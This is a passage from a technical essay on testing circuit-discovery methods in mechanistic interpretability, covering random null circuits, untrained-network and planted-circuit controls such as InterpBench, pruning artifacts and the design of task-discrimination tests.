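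On faithfulness, the IOI and greater-than circuits significantly outperformed random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large can easily lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the chance that it includes all 50 is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

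Under corrupted-prompt ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. A fully ablated model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt, whereas ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which may push the output further from the original. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

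The Python documentation circuit shows why the source of the null circuits matters. Removing it does more harm than removing random edges from outside it, but not more than removing random edges from the whole model. A researcher who ran only the first comparison would have reported a success.

### Random baselines in 2026

Comparisons with random sets have since become common, but some are much harder to pass than others. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 word-copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all 100, so each has a p-value of 0.01. If the circuits had been random sets themselves, on average fewer than one of the 75 would have beaten all 100.

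The random sets were unlikely to work, however, because Bayat Makou and colleagues drew edges uniformly from the whole graph without requiring them to connect. The circuits in their largest model contain about 2.8% of its edges. The probability that a random set of that size includes any given chain of three edges is $0.028^3$, or about one in 45,000. Copying a word relies on such chains, for example from the input to a previous token head, then to an induction head and on to the output.

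A circuit built from high-scoring edges can still perform poorly if those edges don't connect. In the larger models, circuits that EAP-IG built from its top-scoring edges recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that ranking edges independently can leave them disconnected. Some of a circuit's advantage over random sets of edges may therefore come from forming complete paths, which a circuit for any task would do.

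In a harder comparison from their transfer experiment, edges unique to one word-frequency band raised the accuracy of the shared core by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, but the same number of random edges added only 1 to 3%. Because both sets were added to the same connected core, the core alone can't explain the difference.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges, then applied it to seven behaviours it had not trained on. For each behaviour, replacing the circuit with a random subgraph of the same size gave a faithfulness of 0.00, the same as cutting every edge. Khadka calls this a test of specificity, but it compares different sets of edges on the same task. It therefore shows that the number of edges can't explain the circuit's score, but not whether the circuit would also work on other tasks.

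A null that always scores zero also can't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. The agent's circuits had faithfulness scores from 0.83 to nearly 1, and all passed equally easily. The agent had searched only among the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG rated highest, and Khadka notes that within this set "any sufficiently large subgraph clears the target". Random subgraphs of those 3,000 edges would have been a much harder comparison. Khadka did compare the agent's circuits with the same number of EAP-IG's top-scoring edges, and the agent's were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. That comparison tests what the agent adds to EAP-IG, since both sets of edges were chosen for the task.

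Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use two baselines: random sets of the same size and sets of the components with the largest weights. They tested EAP-IG circuits for IOI and greater-than in six models. All twelve circuits scored higher than the random sets. In five cases, the circuit's score was 1.2 to 7.2 times that of the random sets. In the other seven, the ratio was undefined because the random sets scored zero or less.

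These circuits are large. The IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, the one with the ratio of 7.2, keeps 371 of the model's 528 components. A random set of that size leaves out any given component 30% of the time. If ten components are essential, a random set includes all ten only about 3% of the time.

The weight baseline is more informative. For a circuit involved in refusing harmful requests, Seth and colleagues report a score 1.71 times that of the random sets and 1.44 times that of the large-weight set. If the random sets score 1, the large-weight set scores 1.71/1.44, or 1.19. Choosing components by weight size, with no information about refusals, therefore gives about a quarter of the circuit's advantage over the random sets.

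### Groups of heads that fire together

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used null circuits to check a way of finding circuits that takes less compute. Xu measured how sharply each head focused its attention on each of 2,000 prompts, then grouped heads that tended to focus sharply on the same prompts. Xu ran five tests on three models, using both synthetic and natural text for two of the models. Each test ablated one group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. The z-scores below measure how far the group's result lies from the random groups' mean, in units of the random groups' standard deviation.

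| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss, group | Change in loss, random groups | z, loss | z, logit of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 2.0 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 | −3.0 |

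Xu counts the first four groups as validated, although the 25-head group only weakly. The fifth group, from OLMoE, fails. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, and Xu grouped its heads using prompts that took similar routes. The grouping matched known head types better than any of ten groupings based on random divisions of the prompts. But ablating the heads lowered the model's loss, so they had been making its predictions worse. If Xu had tested only the size of the effect, this would have counted as a strong success, so researchers need to specify the expected direction of the effect in advance.

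The four positive results are less secure than their z-scores suggest. With only five random groups, the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.17, however large the z-score. If the random groups' scores are normally distributed, a z-score of 1.8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The z-score of 36.4 is large mainly because the random groups all had nearly the same effect. As Xu points out, the group with that z-score raised the loss slightly less than the OLMo group with a z-score of 1.8.

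The two largest effects on the right token's logit come from the two tests on natural text, where Xu drew the random groups from the whole model. For the synthetic text, Xu drew them from the same layers as the real group, and those z-scores are between 2 and 3. The real group in OLMo is entirely in the first two of 16 layers, while the random groups averaged about one head from those layers. Ablating early heads can disrupt everything downstream, so position may explain much of the difference. The tests can't show how much, because the type of text also differed between them.

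The Pythia score of −52.5 is misleading for another reason. Ablation lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. The loss depends on the correct token's logit relative to the other tokens' logits, so those must have fallen by nearly as much. Accuracy, which is better evidence here, fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

A more basic problem with the synthetic tests is that the models could barely do the task. The intact OLMo model was right on 1% of prompts, and its loss of 9.5 was not far below the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens. A further drop in such poor performance is weak evidence of which heads perform the task.

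### Why uniform random sets are easy to beat

Most of a model's components matter little for any given task, so most random sets make poor circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) searched for greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small under many settings. Together, the 330 circuits it found contained only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. A random set of 100 edges would contain between one and two of those 464 on average.

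A task-blind method can beat a uniform null by picking components that matter for every task. GPT-2 small's first MLP is an extreme case, since patching it alone disables every task. Suppose someone proposes it as a one-component circuit for IOI and compares the damage from removing it with that from removing each of the other 155 heads and MLPs. If none does as much damage, the p-value is 1/156, or 0.006. The same "circuit" would be just as significant for greater-than, subject-verb agreement and every other task.

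Larger circuits can succeed for the same reason. In the earlier example, 40 of 144 heads are important in general. Suppose that ten of those 40 perform IOI, and that a circuit's score depends only on how many of the ten it contains. A task-blind method draws 26 heads from the 40 and happens to include seven of the ten. A uniform random set of 26 heads from all 144 contains seven or more only about once in 4,000 draws, so the task-blind circuit would almost certainly beat 100 random sets and get a p-value of 0.01. If the null circuits also came from the 40 important heads, about half would score at least as well, and the p-value would be about 0.5.

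The same gap appears in real models. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits clearly beat random sets with the same number and type of components, but they were barely specific to their tasks.

### Building stronger nulls

A stronger null shares more of the circuit's general properties, so fewer explanations remain for the circuit's advantage. Each row in this table except the last adds a requirement to the ones above it. The last row uses real circuits instead of random draws.

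| Null circuits | Explanation excluded if the circuit beats them |
|---|---|
| Same number and types of components | Any set this large would do as well |
| Same number in each layer | Components at these depths matter more |
| Similar weight norms | Components with large weights have large effects |
| Similar importance on unrelated text | The components matter for everything |
| The same method's circuits for other tasks | The method finds sets like this whatever the task |

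Null circuits should have the same number of heads, MLPs or edges as the circuit being tested. An edge circuit needs connected null circuits, such as the random paths that Shi and colleagues used. Otherwise the circuit may outperform the null circuits simply because information can pass through it.

A null circuit matched by layer to the published IOI circuit has two randomly drawn heads from layer 0, none from layer 1, one from layer 2 and so on, including six from layer 10. These null circuits share 7.2 heads with the published circuit on average, compared with 4.7 for uniform draws. Matching by layer would have made Xu's natural-text results much easier to interpret.

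**Weight norm.** One can sort the heads in each layer by the norm of their output-value matrices and replace each circuit head with another from the same layer that is close to it in that order. CircuitKIT's large-weight set serves a related purpose, but it is a single set, so comparing the circuit with it can't give a p-value below 1/2. The set may also differ from the circuit in depth. Drawing many matched sets at random avoids both problems.

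Matching null circuits on general importance addresses the main weakness of the other nulls. A researcher would ablate each component on text unrelated to the task, record the damage, and draw null circuits whose components do about as much damage as those in the circuit being tested. None of the studies above did this. The closest comparison is a pruning experiment in which Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of components that each method ranked lowest. On yes-or-no questions, random pruning preserved 51.9% of the model's original accuracy, while the best circuit-finding method, IBCircuit, preserved 98.6%. But pruning by generic loss gradients, which estimate how much removing a component would hurt the model, preserved 102.7%. If IBCircuit had been compared only with random pruning, its result would have looked like strong evidence that information about the task helps.

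Matching for importance can also make the test too strict. Name-copying heads help with names in ordinary text, so their general importance partly reflects the ability that IOI uses. If the unrelated text contains many names, the null circuits will tend to include similar heads, and a real IOI circuit may not outperform them. Some components also have no match. Nothing else in GPT-2 small is as important as the first MLP, so it is better to include that MLP in the circuit and in every null circuit, and match only the other components. The comparison then measures what those other components add.

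A circuit that the same method found for a different task can also serve as a null circuit. It has all of the method's biases, including any tendency to pick hubs, late layers or important heads, whereas matching on measured properties can miss a bias that nobody has thought to measure. It counts as a null circuit for IOI because the method found it without using IOI prompts. If the greater-than circuit does as well on IOI as the IOI circuit does, the test gives no evidence that the method can distinguish between these tasks.

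The number of other tasks then limits how small the p-value can be. With five circuits for other tasks, as with five random sets, the minimum is about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Related tasks also make this null harder to beat for legitimate reasons, so the result depends on the choice of tasks.

### A null for weight-based scores

Weight-based scores need a different kind of null, because they involve no task performance to measure. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the kernel's values with those for random subspaces. A random direction has an average squared projection of 64/768 onto a 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Adding this up over 64 perpendicular directions gives an average kernel of $64^2/768$, or 5.33. With $m = 64$ and $d = 768$, the variance is

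$$\frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)} = 0.0117,$$

so the standard deviation is about 0.11. The distribution is roughly normal, which means that a kernel of 6 would be about six standard deviations above the average.

Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution about using the random distribution to test every pair of heads for significance. They compared it with the kernel values for each combination of weight types in GPT-2 small. The spread was noticeably different even for the closest combination, value weights paired with output weights. For testing differences between the combinations, they recommend a baseline built from the model's own weights.

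Using the wrong spread can produce many false positives. Suppose unrelated heads in a trained model have the same average kernel as random subspaces, but a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.11. A researcher who marks every pair more than three of the random distribution's standard deviations above the average would expect about 13 false positives among GPT-2 small's 9,504 pairs, but would get about 635. An untrained copy of the network would provide another baseline, but its weights, like random subspaces, lack whatever general structure training creates.

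The kernel is the same for every task, so even an accurate null for it could show only that two heads' weights are related. To test whether its top-ranked pairs favour the IOI heads, one can keep the kernel fixed and randomize the labels. The kernel's mean PR-AUC for the 36 labelled heads was 0.395, but many of those heads are in late layers. One could move the labels to 36 random heads, keeping the number in each layer unchanged, recompute the PR-AUC, and repeat this 100 times. If many of these label sets also scored 0.395 or more, the kernel's apparent success could come from depth alone.

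## Control models: untrained networks and planted circuits

Null circuits can show that a circuit is unusual among the parts of GPT-2 small, but not that it is correct, because nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 small does the task. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the method on a control model, for which they know the answer in advance. An untrained network has learned no task, so any circuit the method finds in it is a false positive. In a network with a planted circuit, researchers can count the false positives and the parts of the circuit that the method missed.

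A method needs to be tested on both untrained networks and planted circuits. A method that never returned anything would make no errors on untrained networks, and one that always returned the whole model would never miss part of a planted circuit.

### Sanity checks and control tasks

Adebayo and colleagues made the untrained control well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. When the researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some saliency methods still produced much the same map. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would, so they could not explain what the classifier had learned.

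*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the trained network and uses a control task instead of a control model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations. Hewitt and Liang also gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict those labels. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels is therefore weaker evidence about what the model represents than one with 95% and 70%.

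Both ideas apply to circuits. One can run a circuit-finding method on a network with random weights, or use it to look in a trained network for a circuit for a task that the network doesn't do.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most thorough recent comparison of trained and random transformers tests sparse autoencoders, not circuits. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained these autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

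| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Noise with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Noise with the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Noise with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Trained |
| Noise input | Trained | New noise each time a token occurs |

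Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other text activated the latent. They scored these judgements by ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise-input version stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also similar for trained and random networks. Trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models, where the random networks scored relatively low.

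In random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to one word, such as "trainers", or a handful of words. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broad latents still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may preserve structure already present in language. A random matrix moves the directions that represent different words but doesn't merge them, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for "trainers". They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

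Likewise, a circuit score that is as high on a random network as on a trained one can't be evidence of learned computation. The re-randomised versions are also a better control than the original initialisation, because they keep the overall size of each trained weight matrix and resembled the trained model more closely on several measures. A method that separates trained from untrained networks only because trained weights are larger would fail to tell these versions from the trained model.

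The numerical result doesn't carry over, because a circuit-finding method starts from a task, and an untrained network can't perform one. Suppose an untrained model has a logit difference of 0.02 on clean IOI prompts and 0.01 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.03 then has a faithfulness of (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.02 − 0.01), or 2, and a circuit with a difference of 0 has a faithfulness of −1. Neither score is meaningful, so the researcher has to look at the raw logit differences, which are all negligible compared with GPT-2 small's 3.56.

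The stopping rule then largely determines whether the method returns a false positive. Keeping the top 1,000 edges always yields a circuit, but a threshold fixed in advance at, say, 1% of GPT-2 small's logit difference would probably yield none.

Published studies that run circuit-finding methods on untrained language models are hard to find. Circuit studies more often compare a circuit with random subgraphs of the trained model, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. This tests the circuit, but not what the method does when there is nothing to find. Some research on features does use untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the raw dimensions of language models for meaningful features and repeats the search on random weights. None of 175 candidate features reached the required score of 0.75 in two of the three untrained models, but 11 did in the third. The untrained models'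 average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a researcher who used 0.5 as the baseline would have found apparent features in networks that had learned nothing.

### Circuits that pruning creates

An untrained network is an especially important control for methods that learn which parts to keep, because that learning can itself solve the task. Suppose a network has 100 nodes that respond to the gender of a name. Half push the output towards the right answer by 1, and the other half push it towards the wrong answer by the same amount. The pushes cancel, so the intact network can't do the task. If a search keeps only the 50 nodes that push towards the right answer, it produces a circuit that does the task easily but that the intact network never used.

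This worry arose over a method that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they used gradient descent to find the fewest nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, freezing all other nodes at their mean activations. Each node is a small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. At a given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of similar ability. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

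*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated this approach on two-layer models trained on simple stories and also found small, readable circuits. It then compared the circuits with the intact models in several ways.

In the ordinary task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and uses "he" after a male name. In the nonsense version, the right answer is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy, while the ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that the model's own behaviour is easier to find than an invented one. But a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit and its accuracy would have had no reason to doubt it.

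The model represents the gender of names, so pruning had to create only the link from gender to the two odd answers. Earlier vision studies cited in the post got good performance even from networks with random weights, by masking them. One commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that random networks contain small subnetworks that train well. Another reply pointed out that those subnetworks are still trained, whereas the vision studies needed only the mask.

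In the intact model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task omits this step, and the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence passes on little except the name.

Some nodes responded to different things after pruning. In a circuit for a simplified IOI task, one node had negative activations on female names, but in the intact model it had positive activations on male names. Another node seemed to detect questions in the pruned model, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

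The simplified IOI task uses sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". The researcher pruned the model using only prompts with one male and one female name. A model can answer these prompts correctly by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The intact model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which weren't used in pruning, so these circuits followed the second-name rule that the model didn't use.

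Part of the explanation may be layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Suppose ten nodes in the intact model each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream has size 20. After rescaling, they contribute 10/20, or 0.5, in total. If pruning keeps two of the ten but shrinks the stream to size 4, the contribution is 2/4, also 0.5, so two nodes appear to contribute as much as ten did. When the researcher held the scale at its value in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the scale fixed improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one, so normalisation isn't the whole problem.

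These results are evidence against pruning for small size and low loss, but less direct evidence against the published circuits. The follow-up used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which the follow-up's researcher suspects might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that pruning couldn't have created. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the intact model did make this mistake.

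A comment on the post proposes a stricter way of pruning. After the search has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible. If $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit and $L(M \setminus S)$ the loss with the set $S$ ablated, the circuit's score is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(C) = \max_{S \subseteq M \setminus C} L(M \setminus S).$$

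In ordinary pruning, $S$ is always everything outside the circuit. The adversary may also leave everything running, so $L_{\text{adv}}(C)$ is never lower than the intact model's loss. A circuit therefore can't pass on a task that the intact model can't do, which rules out both the nonsense circuit and the 50 nodes in the example above.

The adversary might also break a faithful circuit by finding a peculiar combination of ablations that exploits noise. The commenter, whose group uses a similar scheme to break weights into simpler parts, therefore requires the adversary to use one combination for a whole batch of prompts. The adversary's gradient-based search may also miss the worst combination, so a circuit that survives could still fail against a better adversary.

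### Planting a circuit in a realistic network

To find out what a method misses, researchers need a model whose circuit they know, so an untrained network won't do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* used networks compiled by Tracr for this purpose, but most of the weights and activations in such networks are zero, which makes them very unlike trained ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new transformers to carry out the same computation with more natural weights.

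They begin by assigning each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one. Training then compares the two networks under resample ablation. Write $H(b \mid V \leftarrow s)$ for the compiled network's output on input $b$ when component $V$ has the activation it would have on input $s$, and $N$ for the new network. If $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $N$ assigned to $V$, one term in the loss is

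$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\big(H(b \mid V \leftarrow s),\; N(b \mid \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between the outputs. It pushes each assigned part to have the same effect as its counterpart.

This doesn't stop parts outside the circuit from interfering. Suppose the task is to compute $3x + 2$, and the circuit is a single node that outputs $3x + 2$. Two nodes outside the circuit output $x$ and $-x$, and the network returns the sum of all three. On input 2, it returns the correct total, 8 + 2 − 2 = 8. Giving the circuit's node its value from input 5 changes the total to 17, which matches what the compiled network would return. But giving the node that outputs $x$ its value from input 5 changes the total from 8 to 11, so a node outside the circuit affects the answer.

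Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness term,

$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; N(b \mid U \leftarrow s)\big),$$

where $U$ is a component outside the planted circuit and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. In the example, this term penalises the change from 8 to 11. A third term rewards the right answer when nothing is ablated. They trained the main models until the networks passed every swap in a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit.

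The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 models. Eighty-five follow small programs, such as one that computes the share of characters that are "x", and one follows a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Components outside the circuit often affected the output without the strictness term. Adding the term left them with little effect under resample or mean ablation, though some still affected the output under zero ablation. This may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely correct, or only that zero ablation also removes constants that the rest of the network depends on.

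### How methods score

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the models. Each method ranks a model's edges and is scored by ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a random edge from the planted circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Both false positives and misses lower this score.

ACDC performed best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. The edge version of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over edges by gradient descent, came next. The version that masks nodes did significantly worse than ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. With planted circuits, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from the node version about 74% of the time.

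This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found very small gradients in these models, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap. Small gradients would handicap plain EAP, which relies on the gradient at a single point, whereas ACDC tests edges with interventions like those used in training.

A method can also get a high ROC-AUC and return a useless circuit. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 edges belong to the planted circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges first, then those ten. Each correct edge outranks 940 of the 990 wrong ones, so the ROC-AUC is about 0.95. But a circuit built from the method's top ten edges, or even its top 50, would contain none of the planted edges.

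Counting the errors directly avoids this problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many edges each method missed or wrongly added in 16 InterpBench models. At the thresholds used, EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per model, and the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, missed 1.90. Missed edges made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors and 81% of CircuitLasso's, so each method made a little over two errors per model. No test on an untrained network could have detected the missed edges.

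Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a graph neural network on the planted circuits in 25 InterpBench cases and had it predict the circuits in 16 others. Its median ROC-AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for an adapted method that learns a separate mask for each case and wasn't given any planted circuits. Because the graph network was trained on planted circuits, it may have learned regularities in how researchers plant them, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits.

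Planted circuits are also useful because language models can recall the IOI circuit from the literature. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what components do. It covers 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, and this variety makes an agent less likely to succeed by remembering a famous result.

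### Whether planted circuits are too artificial

Mueller and colleagues object that InterpBench's tasks are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Gupta and colleagues concede that the models are very small and that each performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same weights. Training a network to follow one mechanism also removes much of what makes natural circuits hard to find. For instance, the strictness term discourages backup components, while a natural network may have several circuits that work equally well.

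Gupta and colleagues answer partly with evidence that their networks are realistic. The new networks' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the compiled networks' weights are. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network at various thresholds and ablated what it rejected. In the 11 cases they sampled, the new networks' accuracy tracked that of ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. These results support the claim that the new networks are more realistic than Tracr's, though that standard is easy to meet.

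InterpBench also replies that it is a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find circuits here won't give faithful results in the largest models. This argument applies only to failures, since success on a small, single-task network is weak evidence that a method will work on GPT-2. Even a failure may not carry over to natural models. Small gradients may make InterpBench's models harder for plain EAP, and EAP does find faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

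Planted circuits can expose errors that performance measures miss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model that computes a known Boolean function. Cross-layer transcoders, which replace parts of a model with more readable ones, could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. The replacement matched the model's behaviour but not its mechanism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with planted features. Three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. Researchers could not have measured that recovery rate in a natural model, because its true features are unknown.

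### What weight-based methods should return

The controls have different implications for a task-blind weight score, such as the composition score or the projection kernel:

| Control | Result from a sound method | Result from a task-blind weight score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | No circuit | Nothing above a random baseline |
| Trained network, nonsense task | No circuit | The same list as for a real task |
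| One planted circuit | That circuit | Possibly that circuit |
| Two planted circuits | A different circuit for each task | The same list for both |

On an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, the projection kernel should average about 5.33, as it does for random subspaces. If the 9,504 pairs of heads varied independently, the highest value would be around 5.75. A researcher who reports the top 20 pairs will get 20 even from an untrained model, so the test has to compare the values with those in the trained model, not just the rankings. A score that depends on weight norms needs a stricter control, in which the researcher replaces each head's weights with noise of the same norm. If the score still ranks the heads in the same order, it doesn't depend on anything the heads learned to compute.

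A task-blind score can pass both versions of this test because training leaves many patterns in the weights. In GPT-2 small, these include the links between previous token heads and induction heads, which are useful for many kinds of text and also belong to the IOI circuit. Like a real detector of the IOI circuit, the score would therefore look informative about IOI in the trained network but not in the untrained one.

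The nonsense task exposes the difference, because the score can't return both an empty circuit for "when" and "is" and a full one for indirect objects. Even in a weight-sparse model, the weights alone don't identify one task's circuit. The components of Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit have only 41 edges in total, few enough to trace by hand, but the circuit uses just nine, and the task determined which nine. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* avoids the difficulty by trying to explain individual weights over all the training text, without assigning them to a task.

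InterpBench is a weak test of task-blindness because each model has only one task. Almost everything that training put into the network belongs to the planted circuit, so a score that only detects trained components could do well. The five methods Gupta and colleagues compared all run the model. One method Tan and colleagues tested takes its features from the weights, but it still learns its mask by running the model on the task.

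A network that performs several tasks is more revealing. *MINAR* (2026) looks for circuits in a single network that runs several graph algorithms, including depth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path method. It ranks the 99,712 edges of the network's shared processor in four ways, one of which uses only the edges' weights. The weight-only ranking is the same for every algorithm, while the gradient-based rankings can differ. But nobody planted these circuits, so one can't check which edges are correct.

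Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in each model as future work. Researchers could then check the answers as well, provided that they score each task separately and compare the results. Suppose a model has 100 heads and two planted circuits of ten heads each, with no heads in common. A task-blind score ranks all 20 circuit heads at the top, in random order. For either task, ten of the 90 heads outside the circuit are mixed in with the correct ones, and the other 80 rank below them. The expected ROC-AUC is (80 + 5)/90, or 0.94, for both tasks, even though the ranking is the same for both.

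## How to design a test of discrimination

Suppose a weight-based and an ablation-based method agree on the IOI circuit. To test whether their circuits are specific to the task, the example study runs both methods on four tasks in GPT-2 small and measures the overlap between every circuit from one method and every circuit from the other. These overlaps form the cross-method part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If both methods discriminate between tasks, their circuits should overlap more for the same task than for different tasks.

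### Choosing the tasks

The four tasks are IOI, country-capital, hypernymy and gender bias. Hanna and colleagues had already found circuits for all four in GPT-2 small, so suitable pairs of clean and corrupted prompts exist.

Before running either method, the researcher writes down how the tasks should relate. Country-capital and hypernymy both involve recalling a fact about a noun, so their circuits may share parts. IOI and gender bias should have little in common with the other tasks or with each other. The researcher therefore predicts the highest overlap between circuits for the same task, less between country-capital and hypernymy, and low overlap for all other pairs.

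The plan also has to specify the exact prompt templates that both methods will use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that circuits often fail to transfer even between variants of one task. If one method used two-person sentences and the other used three-person sentences, low agreement might reflect the prompts rather than the methods.

### Selecting a task's circuit from the weights

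The projection kernel and the composition score each give one ranking for the whole model. If the researcher takes the top 20 heads as the circuit for every task, each method's weight-based circuits are identical across tasks, so neither method can pass the test. To get a circuit for each task, the researcher needs a selection rule, stated in advance, that uses the task's definition but not the ablation results.

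MAPS, the method that classified the IOI name movers from their weights, has such a rule built in. As *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* describes, the user defines a relation $R$ by a set $\mathcal{D}_R$ of token pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). For each head, MAPS multiplies the embedding, output-value and unembedding matrices to get a matrix $M$. Its entry for tokens $s$ and $t$ is how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. The head's score is the share of pairs for which the right answer is among the $k$ most promoted tokens:

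$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in\mathcal{D}_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right],$$

where $M_s$ is the row for $s$. If a head has the right capital among its top ten tokens for 30 of 50 countries, it scores 0.6. Reversing the sign of $M$ finds heads that suppress the answer.

All four tasks correspond to relations that MAPS can score. In Pythia 12B, a larger model, its developers removed the heads that scored highest for each relation and measured accuracy on that relation and on up to five control tasks:

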